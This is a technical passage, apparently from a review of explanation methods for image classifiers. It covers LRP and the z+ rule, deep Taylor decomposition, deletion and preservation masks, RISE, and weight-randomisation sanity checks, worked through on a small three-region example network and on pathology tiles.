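Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts with the class score at the output in place of a probability. Each unit passes its relevance to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its sum. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes the total as conserved from layer to layer, except for what the biases and small constants added for numerical stability absorb. LRP is a family of methods because there are several ways to weight the contributions. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, give the one called the αβ rule, which treats positive and negative contributions separately:

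R(j) = Σ_i [ α·(a_j·w_ji)⁺ / Σ_k (a_k·w_ki)⁺ − β·(a_j·w_ji)⁻ / Σ_k (a_k·w_ki)⁻ ]·R(i), with α − β = 1

Here (·)⁺ denotes the positive part of a number and (·)⁻ the negative part. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 removes the second term. If the activations are also non-negative, only positive weights give positive contributions, and the first term becomes a_j·w_ji⁺ / Σ_k a_k·w_ki⁺. This is the conditional winning probability of Excitation Backprop. Samek and colleagues note this equivalence, as do Montavon and colleagues in their 2017 review.

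With α = 1 and β = 0, LRP and Excitation Backprop differ only in their starting value. In the three-region network, LRP with these settings gives (2, 2, 0), which is the MWP map multiplied by the score of 4. Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods experimentally. Since the rules coincide at α = 1 and β = 0, any difference in the results must come from other LRP settings, the layer where the map is taken or the processing of the finished map.

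Perhaps the rule keeps reappearing because it is practical. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that it has no parameter to tune and needs no stabilising constant, and shows that it can be computed as a modified form of gradient times input.

### The derivation from deep Taylor decomposition

Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, derived the same formula differently and called it the z+ rule. They wanted to explain an image's score by comparing the image with a root point, a similar image whose score is zero. Finding a root point for an entire network is slow and may fail, so they applied a Taylor expansion to one unit at a time and chose a root point for that unit's relevance from the values its inputs can take.

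After a ReLU, inputs can't be negative, so the root point is found by scaling down all the excitatory inputs by the same factor, with the inhibitory ones held fixed, until the unit's activation reaches zero. For h1, which computes x1 + 2·x2 − x3, reducing regions 1 and 2 to a quarter of their values gives (0.5, 0.25, 1), where 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. Region 1 has dropped by 1.5 and region 2 by 0.75. Multiplying these drops by the weights of 1 and 2 gives contributions of 1.5 each, which add up to the activation of 3. The shares are (0.5, 0.5, 0), as before.

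Under this derivation, the shares describe how much of a unit's activation disappears as its supporting inputs fade out together. Region 3's input stays fixed, so it gets zero however strongly it inhibits the unit. The derivation also has two stated properties, that relevance adds up to the output and that no value is negative. Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that the second property requires assuming that no pixel contradicts the presence of the object. In Zhang and colleagues' paper, the same assumption follows from excluding negative weights from the contest.

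Deep Taylor decomposition can also carry relevance down to the pixels, using a separate rule for the bottom layer based on the smallest and largest values a pixel can have. Montavon and colleagues tested this rule on a network with a single hidden layer of 400 units, trained to detect a handwritten 0, 1, 2 or 3 beside a distracting digit. Most of the relevance fell on the target digit, and the pixels' relevance scores added up to the network's output, as the theory requires.

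That network was designed to be easy to explain. Its biases had to be zero or negative, so its output is zero when all its inputs are zero. Ordinary training also allows positive biases. A unit that computes ReLU(x + 5) has no root point among non-negative inputs, because its output for them is always at least 5. The z+ rule still assigns all of the unit's relevance to x, even if x is 0.1 and nearly all the activation comes from the bias.

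In deeper networks, the derivation must also approximate a unit's relevance as its activation multiplied by a positive constant. Samek and colleagues justify this by arguing that the factor depends only weakly on any one activation. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, reply that this can hold at best close to the input, and that the method does not keep the root points close enough. A ReLU network is linear only within limited regions of its input space, and a first-order expansion is exact only if the root point is in the same region as the input. Sixt and Landgraf checked the root points of four rules, including z+, on 1,000 random inputs to a small untrained network. With every rule, some root points fell in a different region from the input.

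Sixt and Landgraf mainly object to the freedom in choosing root points. If the root points stay constant when the input changes slightly, the method reduces to a form of gradient times input. They prove that if the root points may vary with the input, as they do for the z+ rule, suitable choices can justify any heatmap. This seems to me a decisive reason not to treat deep Taylor decomposition as a guarantee of faithfulness. The derivation is still useful for interpreting the shares at a single unit, where the arithmetic for h1 is exact.

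### What the inhibitory connections carried

In the image (2, 1, 3), region 3 is three times as strong as before. Now h1 is 1, h2 is 4, and the tumour score has fallen from 4 to −2. Although the score is now negative, the MWP map for tumour is still (0.5, 0.5, 0), because region 3 acts only through connections that the walk can't use.

Inhibition can also carry evidence in favour of a class. Suppose a unit that responds to orderly glands lowers the tumour score, and tumour cells weaken its response. The cells then raise the tumour score through two negative connections in a row. The simplest case is the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) from the saturation example. Its output has no excitatory connection, so Excitation Backprop assigns no probability to x. In the equivalent network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), all the probability reaches x. Excitation Backprop therefore lacks implementation invariance,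 as does Guided Backprop.

But ignoring inhibition can also help Excitation Backprop where the output is flat. With two equal clusters of tumour cells in view (x = 2), the slopes of the two units in ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) cancel. Excitation Backprop follows only the first unit and gives each cluster 0.5, which is a sensible attribution. With the other wiring, the map is blank again.

Some LRP rules keep the negative contributions or reduce them without removing them. The γ rule increases each positive weight by a factor of 1 + γ before calculating the shares. At γ = 0 it is the basic LRP rule, which for ReLU networks equals gradient times input, and Sixt and Landgraf show that it approaches the z+ rule as γ grows. They also describe a mixed scheme that uses the basic rule in the fully connected layers near the output and z+ in the convolutional layers. The original three-region image, with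 a score of 4, shows what each rule does:

| Rule | Relevance of h1 and h2 | Relevance of regions 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic LRP (γ = 0) | 6, −2 | 4, 3, −3 |
| γ = 1 | 4.8, −0.8 | 2.7, 2.3, −1.1 |
| Basic at the top, z+ below | 6, −2 | 3, 2, −1 |
| z+ throughout | 4, 0 | 2, 2, 0 |

Every row sums to 4, apart from rounding, so we can't use conservation to tell which one is right. The αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1 also preserves contradicting evidence, which Samek and colleagues count among its strengths, but it assigns 8 to h1 and −4 to h2. This makes the negative side look half as strong as the positive side, when it was a third as strong.

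Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, argue that negative relevance is crucial for another reason. The z+ rule makes every layer's matrix of shares non-negative, and multiplying many such matrices gradually erases the influence of the layers nearest the output.

### Testing the two assumptions

Zhang and colleagues assume that activations are non-negative and that a unit's activation rises with its confidence that some visual feature is present.

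They base the second assumption on earlier studies of what units at different depths respond to. In one respect the assumption requires less than it seems to, because the scale of the activation doesn't matter. Multiplying the weights into h1 by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 doesn't change any share. A large positive bias is more of a problem, because it keeps the unit active even when its feature is absent.

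A heatmap that looks right isn't evidence for the assumption either. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, analyse a group of backward rules that includes z+ and Guided Backprop. They prove that in a network with one sufficiently large hidden layer and random weights, the signal these rules pass back approximates the input image. The signal therefore shows recognisable objects even though the random units haven't learned to detect anything.

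The first assumption holds after any ReLU and fails wherever activations can be negative. For functions with a negative minimum, Zhang and colleagues propose shifting the activations so that the lowest possible value becomes zero. Their printed formula adds the minimum, which would make the activations more negative, so the sign must be a slip and the minimum should be subtracted. For example, tanh ranges from −1 to 1, and subtracting −1 shifts this range to between 0 and 2.

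The shift keeps the shares valid as probabilities but changes what they mean. For example, if two tanh units have equal weights and activations of 0 and 1, the second would get all the probability without the shift. With the shift, the activations become 1 and 2, so the first unit gets a third of the probability even though it added nothing to the sum.

Vision transformers have this problem in most of their layers. Their usual activation function, GELU, resembles a smoothed ReLU that dips to about −0.17 for moderately negative inputs and returns towards zero for very negative ones. After subtracting the minimum, a unit with a very negative input would therefore have a larger activation than one at the bottom of the dip, contrary to the second assumption. Many other layers receive their inputs from layer normalisation, which recentres the activations around an average and has no natural minimum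 to subtract.

*Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) calls LRP incompatible with GELU for this reason. It keeps only the connections where activation times weight is non-negative, so a negative activation with a negative weight counts as support. This rule matches the αβ formula with α = 1 and β = 0 but no longer matches Excitation Backprop, which selects connections by the sign of the weight alone.

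Attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different patches, creates another difficulty. The walk assumes fixed weights, but attention weights depend on the image. *Playing the network backward* explains that this dependence, and a similar one in layer normalisation, breaks conservation. A common remedy is to hold the attention weights and normalisation statistics at their forward-pass values and send relevance only through the content that the patches exchange. The resulting map doesn't show why the network attended to one patch over another. The AttnLRP method also passes relevance through the calculation of the attention weights.

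Two recent papers show what has replaced a pure z+ rule. *HiLRP* (2026) holds the attention weights fixed, passes relevance unchanged through GELU and layer normalisation, and uses the γ rule in linear and convolutional layers, which reduces negative contributions but keeps them. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) treats attention, GELU and layer normalisation in much the same way on DINOv3, a vision transformer, and reports that this conserves relevance substantially better than also propagating it through the attention calculation. It measures pixels against each image's average colour to avoid the problem that gradient times input has with black pixels.

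## Meaningful perturbations

Saliency maps and Excitation Backprop both use the unaltered image. The alternative is to cover part of the image and run the network again. Zeiler and Fergus did this in 2013 with a method now called occlusion. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's top prediction became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. Occlusion also showed that a unit can respond strongly without having much effect on the predicted class. In a photograph of a car, the most active units in the top convolutional layer responded to the lettering, but the prediction was most sensitive to the wheel.

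Like gradient times input, occlusion can miss how regions act in combination. In the three-region network, deleting regions 1 and 2 together lowers the tumour score by 5, not 7, and a patch that covers one region at a time can't show this. The occlusion map is also blank for the two clusters of tumour cells on the plateau.

Users must also choose a patch size. Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison (2021) point out in *Believe The HiPe* that users can't know the scale of the important features in advance, so they may have to try several sizes. Testing every combination of small patches is impractical, because even a 28 by 28 grid has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible subsets.

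### Explanations as testable rules

Fong and Vedaldi replace the sliding patch with a search for the region to delete. They define an explanation as a rule that predicts how a model responds to certain inputs. One such rule is "Rotating the image doesn't change the answer", and we can measure its faithfulness by rotating new images and counting how often the answer changes. They also want rules to be informative. A rule that covers all rotations up to 30 degrees implies the rule for rotations up to 10 degrees, so the 30-degree rule is the better explanation if both hold.

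For a single image, the rule becomes that deleting a particular region makes the score drop sharply. We can test this by editing the image, whereas a value of 0.5 on an MWP map doesn't predict the result of any edit. The gradient is also a rule in this sense, since it predicts the effect of any small change. Fong and Vedaldi consider deletion a more natural change for finding which regions matter.

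With m(u) as the mask value at pixel u (1 keeps it, 0 deletes it), the edited image Φ(x₀; m) depends on one of three infills:

- Constant: m(u)·x₀(u) + (1 − m(u))·μ₀, where μ₀ is an average colour.
- Noise: m(u)·x₀(u) + (1 − m(u))·η(u), where η(u) is random Gaussian noise.
- Blur: a Gaussian-weighted average of the pixels around u, with a blur width of σ₀·(1 − m(u)).

The maximum blur width σ₀ is 10 pixels. The formula printed in the 2017 paper uses σ₀·m(u), which would blur the pixels that the mask keeps. The version above matches the rest of the paper and the formula in its 2019 follow-up.

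The "deletion game" looks for the smallest deletion that makes the score of class c drop:

m* = argmin over m of λ·Σ_u (1 − m(u)) + f_c(Φ(x₀; m))

The sum is the deleted amount, and λ sets its price. The "preservation game" looks for the smallest part of the image that keeps the score high:

m* = argmin over m of λ·Σ_u m(u) − f_c(Φ(x₀; m))

Gradient descent on the mask solves either problem. If the infill is zero and the search starts from the full image, the first step follows gradient times input. Later steps compute new gradients on images that the mask has already changed, so the search can detect the combined effect of several regions.

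### Artefacts and how to suppress them

In this simple form, the search tends to fail because a mask with a free value at every pixel can turn the image into an adversarial example. Fong and Vedaldi show a mask that stops GoogLeNet from recognising a cup by adding fine swirls along the cup's rim. In another photograph, the mask should have deleted a pole but instead added sharp marks to the sky. Both masks lower the probability, as the objective requires, but they reveal little about how the network recognises a cup or a pole in an ordinary photograph.

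The full objective therefore has two more parts:

min over m of λ₁·Σ_u (1 − m(u)) + λ₂·Σ_u |∇m(u)|^β + E_τ[f_c(Φ(x₀(· − τ); m))]

The second term is a total-variation penalty, which adds up the changes between neighbouring mask values. The last term averages the network's output over small random shifts τ between the image and the mask. Fong and Vedaldi also learn the mask at low resolution and enlarge it.

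| Part | Setting | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Area penalty | λ₁ = 10⁻⁴ | Stops the mask from deleting everything |
| Total-variation penalty | λ₂ = 10⁻², β = 3 | Makes sharp edges in the mask expensive |
| Coarse mask | 28 × 28 cells, enlarged 8 times and smoothed | Rules out patterns at the level of single pixels |
| Random jitter | Shifts of 0 to 3 pixels | Defeats patterns that need exact alignment |
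| Blur infill | Up to 10 pixels wide | Avoids the strong colour contrasts of grey or noise |

With β = 3, a drop from 1 to 0 between two neighbouring cells adds 1 to the penalty, while the same drop in four equal steps adds 4 × (1/4)³ = 1/16. The penalty is therefore smaller for gradual slopes. The search runs for 300 iterations on GoogLeNet.

By default, the method minimises the softmax probability, not the class score. This probably makes artefacts easier to find, because the mask can lower the target class's probability by raising another class's score. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, saw more artefacts in the deletion game than in the preservation game and suspect that this is why. There are many ways to make one of the 999 other classes more likely, but few to make an image look more like one particular class by accident.

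To check that their masks didn't depend on fine structure, Fong and Vedaldi blurred them further and applied a threshold, which left simple shapes with hard edges. They used these shapes to edit 5,000 ImageNet photographs with all three infills. As they raised the threshold, GoogLeNet's probability for the target class fell quickly with each infill. This is decent evidence that the masks cover regions that matter, whatever the infill. However, a higher threshold also deletes more of the image, so some of the fall would occur with any growing shape, and they didn't compare their shapes with randomly placed ones of equal size.

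### The spoon and the chocolate sauce

One mask for the class "chocolate sauce" highlighted a spoon, although the photograph also contained a jar full of sauce. To test this, Fong and Vedaldi manually blurred a box around the spoon and then a box around the jar. Blurring the spoon lowered the class probability more. They suggest that ImageNet's "chocolate sauce" photographs contain more spoons than jars, which seemed to be true of the ones they looked at. If so, the spoon is the same kind of shortcut as a scanner's colour cast.

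The edit supports the claim that this prediction depended more on the spoon than on the jar. The claim about the training photographs has less support, because nobody retrained the network on photographs with fewer spoons to see whether its reliance on them disappeared.

Researchers can also use the masks to test a hypothesis across many images. Fong and Vedaldi noticed that the masks for animals seemed to delete faces more than feet, so they compared mask values at the eyes and feet in 3,558 photographs from 76 classes. Lower values mean stronger deletion, and the eyes had the lower average value in every class. The average value at the feet was 3.82 times that at the eyes for tigers, but only 1.07 times for bison.

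### How the penalty changes the answer

The three-region network is small enough to solve the deletion game exactly. With zero infill and x = (2, 1, 1), a mask (m1, m2, m3) gives the score

S = 2·ReLU(2·m1 + 2·m2 − m3) − m2 − m3

The best mask minimises S plus λ times the deleted amount, (1 − m1) + (1 − m2) + (1 − m3). It depends on λ:

| λ | Best mask | Score after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Above 4 | (1, 1, 1) | 4 |
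| Between 3 and 4, such as 3.5 | (0, 1, 1) | 0 |
| Below 3, such as 1 | (0, 0.5, 1) | −1.5 |

At λ = 3.5, deleting region 1 lowers the score by 4, which is more than the penalty for deleting it. Deleting region 2 as well would increase the penalty by more than it lowers the score. At λ = 1, the search also deletes half of region 2. It stops there because h1 has just reached zero, and deleting more would only weaken h2, which counts against tumour, so the score would rise again.

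Region 2's value of 0.5 is the point at which a hidden unit switches off, though on a heatmap it would look like medium importance. Region 3 is kept at every λ because deleting it would raise the score, so the map doesn't distinguish evidence against the class from regions that have no effect.

Nothing in the network or the image determines λ. Judging by eye, Chang and colleagues found that the 2017 method needed a penalty about five times as large as theirs to give comparable maps, and that every method they tried produced artefacts when the penalty was low. A total-variation penalty that was too strong erased part of the evidence.

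### What counts as absent

The deletion game assumes that the infill removes the information in a region without adding any, but none of the three infills does this reliably. A grey patch adds edges and a shape. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) warn in *RISE* that an oval region on a plain canvas may look like a balloon to a classifier. Blur avoids hard edges but leaves information behind, and *RISE* observes that a good classifier can often use the surroundings to make up for the missing detail.

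On a pathology slide, a blur of 10 pixels would smear the nuclei but keep the average colour of the tissue. If a network relies on a scanner's colour cast, the blur does not remove the cast, so no mask can lower the score that way. Replacing a region with the average colour of slides from many scanners would remove the cast, but a flat patch of that colour does not look like real tissue, so part of the change in score may be a response to the patch itself.

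Chang and colleagues replace the infill with generated content. Their question is how the network would respond, on average, if the hidden region contained something plausible:

p(c | x_rest) = E[p(c | x_rest, x_region)]

FIDO averages the classifier's output over replacement content that fits the visible part of the image. A generative model trained to complete photographs produces samples of this content. FIDO learns the probability of keeping each cell of a 56-by-56 grid. At each step, it draws several binary masks from these probabilities, fills the removed cells with generated content and adjusts the probabilities. One image takes about a minute on a GPU.

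Judged by eye, the generated infill gave more compact maps with fewer artefacts than blur, noise or the average colour. The maps also included context, such as the net around a tench (a kind of fish) in one photograph, which may have been part of the evidence. Adding the generator to the 2017 search wasn't enough, because the 2017 masks have intermediate values and the result depended heavily on the threshold used to turn them into gaps.

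As Chang and colleagues acknowledge, the explanation can only be as good as the generator. One trained on everyday photographs would be a poor choice for tissue. Even with a perfect generator, the method measures what a region adds to its surroundings, which for repetitive tissue could be very little. If a tile shows a solid sheet of tumour cells and the mask hides one of them, the most plausible infill is another tumour cell. The score then stays the same and the hidden cell gets a low value, although the network may have used it.

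*Activation-Deactivation* (2025) argues that masking pixels creates inputs outside the training distribution. It instead leaves the image unchanged and switches off the parts of the model that correspond to the area that would have been masked. This avoids having to choose replacement pixels but, unlike masking, requires access to the network's internals.

### When there is no single smallest region

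The earlier example has two equal clusters of tumour cells. With the maximum score set to 1, a mask that keeps a fraction m1 of the first cluster and m2 of the second gives a score of min(1, m1 + m2).

In the deletion game, removing one cluster adds λ to the penalty and leaves the score unchanged. Removing both adds 2λ and lowers the score by 1. The best mask therefore deletes both clusters if λ is below 0.5 and neither if it is above. In the preservation game, keeping the second cluster doesn't raise the score if the first is already kept. For any λ below 1, the best mask keeps one cluster's worth of tumour, which may be the first cluster, the second or half of each.

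A pathologist would see two highlighted clusters on the deletion map but might see only one on the preservation map, even if the network had detected both tumours. Both maps are right about the network, because both clusters must be deleted to lower the score, while either one is sufficient to maintain it. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) choose sufficiency for their masks in *What Pixels Are Enough?* and note that the same information may exist in more than one part of an image. *Activation-Deactivation* works with minimal sufficient sets of pixels, and the tool it uses can extract several from one image.

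The two clusters also make the search difficult. Gradient descent from the full image starts on the plateau, where the score has no slope. Only the area penalty then affects the mask, and it favours keeping the whole image, so the search returns an empty map even when deleting both clusters would be much better. Fong and Vedaldi avoid this by starting with a deletion that already works, the smallest circle in the centre of the image that produces 99% of the drop in score from blurring the whole image. Here that circle would have to cover most of both clusters, and the search could then restore the tissue between them.

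This initial circle suits photographs with one object in the middle. Tumour cells can lie anywhere in a tile, and if they are near its edges, the initial circle has to cover almost the whole tile. The search is local whichever circle it starts from, so the region it finds may not be the smallest.

### Fixing the area

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, revised the method because its penalties had no common unit. A score, an area and a measure of smoothness can't be added in any principled way, so two masks found with different penalties aren't comparable. They fix the area instead. For a given fraction a of the image, they look for the mask of that size that preserves the highest score:

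m_a = argmax of S(m ⊗ x) over smooth masks m with area a

Here m ⊗ x is the image with everything outside the mask blurred. The method repeats the search for several mask areas and takes the smallest whose score reaches a chosen level, usually the score of the untouched image. The result is called an extremal perturbation.

To hold the area fixed, the program sorts all the mask values and compares them with a list of zeros followed by ones, where the fixed area determines the number of each. It penalises any difference heavily, so the mask ends up almost binary and the exact weight of this penalty matters little. The mask is constructed to be smooth, so it needs no smoothness penalty. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that this removes the sensitivity to λ.

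In the three-region network, region 1 alone gives a score of 4, the same as the whole image, so the smallest sufficient area is one region. Keeping regions 1 and 2 gives 7, because this removes region 3, which is evidence against a tumour. Fong and colleagues found the same effect in a photograph of a porcupine, where about 15% of the image scored higher than the whole image.

They also found that, for 98.45% of ImageNet's validation images, the score rises steadily as the mask grows towards the smallest sufficient area. They take this to mean that the network (VGG16) usually accumulates evidence monotonically. But the test is lenient because they used only six areas, from 5% to 80%. An image whose smallest sufficient area is 20% contributes a single comparison, between 5% and 10%.

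Fixing the area leaves open what should count as absent, since the infill is still blur. There can also be more than one smallest region. With the two clusters, the preservation version stops at the area of one cluster and may return either. A hybrid version instead maximises the score of the kept part minus the score of the rest. This difference is 1 − 1 = 0 for one cluster and 1 − 0 = 1 for both, so the hybrid version favours keeping both.

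Fong and colleagues claim to have removed all tunable settings from the optimisation problem. Cooper and colleagues disagree, listing the learning rate, the number of steps and the amount of blur among the choices that remain. They also object that a binary mask hides differences in importance within the selected region. The method is slow, with 1,600 steps for each area. When Cooper and colleagues timed it, it took about 53 seconds per image, compared with less than a tenth of a second for the plain gradient.

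### Random masks and coarse-to-fine search

RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, does without an optimiser. It draws thousands of random masks, runs the network on each masked image and gives every pixel the average output over the masks that kept it:

R(u) = E[f(x ⊙ M) | M(u) = 1]

Each mask starts as a 7 by 7 grid of cells that are on or off with equal probability. RISE enlarges the grid smoothly to avoid sharp edges, shifts it by a random amount, and fills the removed area of the image with zeros. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. Because RISE needs only the network's outputs, it also works on a model whose weights are secret. In one photograph of sheep, ResNet-50 also predicted a cow, and the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

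The three-region network has only eight binary masks, so RISE can compute its average exactly. For the class score, it gives (4, 3.5, 1). Region 3 has a positive value even though it counts against tumour. Its value has to be compared with 2.25, the average over all eight masks, to see that keeping the region lowers the score. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes these values as the mean prediction when a pixel is included.

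RISE finds both of the redundant clusters because some masks remove them together. Each cluster gets an average of 1, while empty background gets 0.75. With five redundant clusters, the background would get about 0.97, and sampling noise could easily hide the difference. Petsiuk and colleagues themselves report noisy maps, especially for objects of varying size. The average also doesn't show which combinations produced it. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* describes this as a general weakness of perturbation methods, which usually reduce their experiments to one score per region.

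Cooper and colleagues introduced Hierarchical Perturbation to save time. It first occludes large overlapping squares, filling each with its own average colour, and adds any drop in the score to the map. It then divides only the squares that reach the midpoint between the lowest and highest values so far, and continues down to squares of 4 by 4 pixels. On ResNet-50 this took just under a second per image, compared with more than 23 seconds for RISE. The method has no random element, and the user doesn't have to guess a patch size.

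Like occlusion, it perturbs one place at a time, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore misses joint effects between separate regions. On a 224-by-224 tile, their formula makes the largest squares 56 pixels wide. Two redundant clusters further apart than that would never disappear together, and the map would be blank. This is a serious limitation for tissue, where the same kind of cell recurs across a tile.

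### Masks since 2025

*Extremal Contours* (Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) restricts the mask further than a coarse grid does by learning only the outline of a single region. A sum of a few waves gives the outline's distance from a central point in each direction. Such a shape can't form the speckles or swirls that exploit a network's weaknesses. The search favors a region that preserves the network's internal representation of the image when kept and destroys it when deleted, so the result explains that representation rather than the score of a particular class.

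The evidence that the contours are more faithful than the 2019 masks is weak. On 100 ImageNet photographs, the contours had a faithfulness correlation of 0.050 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.091 for the masks. On a transformer trained with the self-supervised DINO method, the contours scored higher, at 0.045 compared with −0.052. All four values are close to zero. The contours' shape is also a limitation. A single outline around two distant clusters must also enclose the tissue between them. The method allows several outlines, but it favours rounded regions and captures elongated ones poorly.

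SEAMS, the method of Trędowicz and colleagues, keeps a free value for every pixel but changes the infill for the removed area to a mixture of a blurred copy of the image and a copy strongly distorted by warping, flipping and recolouring. The distorted copy is meant to stop the search from relying on colours and textures that would survive a blur. The search looks for a small mask that keeps a chosen output close to its original value, and learns the mask's size along the way. A fixed penalty on that size brings back the trade-off that the 2019 method had removed.

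The masks were compact and stable across random starts. Trędowicz and colleagues also found that different architectures often had different sufficient regions, even when the masks preserved the output equally well. A mask found for one network therefore doesn't reliably show which regions another uses, even if both give the same answer. For pathology, the infill may need to change, because a warped copy of a tile full of tumour cells still contains tumour cells. The search could then remove most of the original tumour cells and still keep the score high, because the infill contains copies of them.

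## Does the map depend on the class and the trained weights?

A heatmap is supposed to explain why a particular network gave a particular class its score. It can't do that if it is identical for "tumour" and "healthy", or if it stays the same after random numbers replace the trained weights, because the scores differ and the map doesn't. A method's maps can depend on the class without depending on the weights, or vice versa. *CASE* (2025), which proposes a way to separate the evidence for competing classes, concentrates on dependence on the class and finds that many activation-based methods produce nearly identical maps for different classes.

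### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised a test of the second requirement. They computed a map with the trained network, replaced some of the weights with random numbers, then computed the map again and compared it with the original. In the cascading version of the test, they randomised the layers successively from the output layer down until the whole network was random. They also randomised single layers while leaving the rest intact.

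Another test uses a new network trained on the same images with shuffled labels. Training continues until the network gets more than 95% of the shuffled labels right, which it can only do by memorising them. On new images it is no better than guessing. A map that reflects the relationship between images and labels should therefore differ between this network and one trained on the correct labels.

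The largest network they tested was Inception v3, trained on ImageNet. They randomised its weights in 17 steps. The other networks were small ones for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They compared maps by the rank order of the pixel values, with and without their signs, and by two measures of visual structure. One is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the averages, variances and covariance of small patches and equals 1 for identical maps.

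The gradient passed, and so did Grad-CAM, a method that weights the activations of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients. Guided Backprop failed because its maps barely changed however much of the network was random. Sixt and colleagues later confirmed that a bug in the code had made the Guided Backprop maps look identical even with the early layers randomised. But in their own run, the map still didn't change when they randomised the last layer.

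Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. Their maps for a photograph of a bird still showed its outline after the weights in several blocks of Inception v3 were randomized, and the rank correlation with the original maps stayed high when computed on absolute values. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply gradients by the image, so its outlines remain visible even when the gradients are random.

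Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, which uses no network, and found that some closely resembled it. On stained tissue, an edge detector would outline the nuclei regardless of what the classifier had learned.

SmoothGrad's result in these tests seems to depend on the network. Its maps changed substantially in the 2018 label test. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, randomised a leaf classifier from the top down and compared maps for 40 images. With the output layer and the last feature block randomised, the SmoothGrad maps still had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the originals, compared with 0.37 for Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad's correlation dropped to 0.32 once the next blocks were random too. SmoothGrad also pointed to the diseased spots more often than Grad-CAM did, but *FedXCrop* advises caution about this result because the SmoothGrad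 maps changed so little in the first stage of randomisation.

### How the z+ rule loses the class

Adebayo and colleagues didn't test Excitation Backprop, but Sixt and colleagues analysed it along with other methods that use the z+ rule, which shares relevance among a unit's inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. They found that these methods largely ignore the later layers because of the rule's arithmetic.

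Suppose a layer has two units. The first passes 70% of its relevance to one unit below and 30% to another, and the second passes 40% and 60% to the same two units. These shares form a matrix with rows (0.7, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.6), where each column belongs to one upper unit. If the upper units represent "tumour" and "healthy", the maps for the two classes are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6), which differ by 0.3 in each entry.

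A second layer with the same shares gives the maps (0.61, 0.39) and (0.52, 0.48), which differ by 0.09. After a third layer the maps are (0.583, 0.417) and (0.556, 0.444), and the difference is 0.027. After ten layers the difference is about 0.000006. Both classes then have nearly the same map, about (0.57, 0.43), so a reader can't tell from the map which class it was computed for.

A matrix has rank one if all its columns point in the same direction. Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of non-negative matrices tends to rank one as the number of matrices grows. Each additional layer replaces the columns of the product with weighted mixtures of the old columns. Because no weights are negative, each mixture points in a direction between those of the old columns, so the directions can only move closer together. The columns may still differ in length, but programs remove this difference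 when they rescale heatmaps for display.

The theorem requires the matrices to approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Non-negative columns are orthogonal only if the two upper units share no inputs, as happens with distant units in a convolutional layer. A 1-by-1 convolution never mixes positions, so the columns converge only within each position. Overlapping 3-by-3 convolutions mix neighbouring positions, so the columns converge across the image, though more slowly than in fully connected layers.

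A real network has a limited number of layers, so it matters how quickly the columns converge. In a simulation using random non-negative matrices with sizes similar to the layers of the convolutional network VGG-16, the columns became identical up to rounding error after seven multiplications.

Sixt and colleagues then tested trained VGG-16 and ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet photographs. VGG-16 has several fully connected layers at the top, while ResNet-50 has one and also uses skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. For each photograph, they compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. The SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for the methods that converge and ranged from about 0.4 to 0.8 for the others, including the gradient. In one example, z+ maps from VGG-16 for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" had a summed absolute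 difference of only 0.000371 after rescaling.

The randomisation test divided the methods into the same groups on both networks. On VGG-16, the maps of the converging methods stayed almost the same even after the weights of some convolutional layers were randomised.

Sixt and colleagues use a further test that involves no class and leaves the trained weights unchanged. They replace the relevance at some layer with each of two unrelated random vectors, pass both down and measure the cosine of the angle between the results. A cosine of 1 means that the lower layers produce the same map whatever arrives from above. All the modified backward rules they tested reached at least 0.99, except basic LRP and the DeepLIFT method. Even on a six-layer network, the median for the z+ rule was above 0.999999.

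DeepLIFT passes down positive and negative relevance and mixes the two. When Sixt and colleagues removed only the mixing, DeepLIFT converged like the other methods. This supports their claim that negative relevance preserves the influence of the later layers, at least for this family of methods.

### Changing only the top weights

The rank-one result needs many layers, but even in a network with two layers, the Excitation Backprop map can stay the same when the weights change. In the three-region network, the tumour score is 2·h1 − h2. Changing the top weights from (2, −1) to (0.5, −4) lowers the score to 0.5 × 3 − 4 × 2 = −6.5. If the "healthy" score stays at 1, the probability of tumour falls from about 95% to about 0.06%.

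| | Top weights (2, −1) | Top weights (0.5, −4) |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour score | 4 | −6.5 |
| Saliency map | (2, 3, 3) | (0.5, 3, 4.5) |
| Gradient times input | (4, 3, −3) | (1, −3, −4.5) |
| MWP map | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
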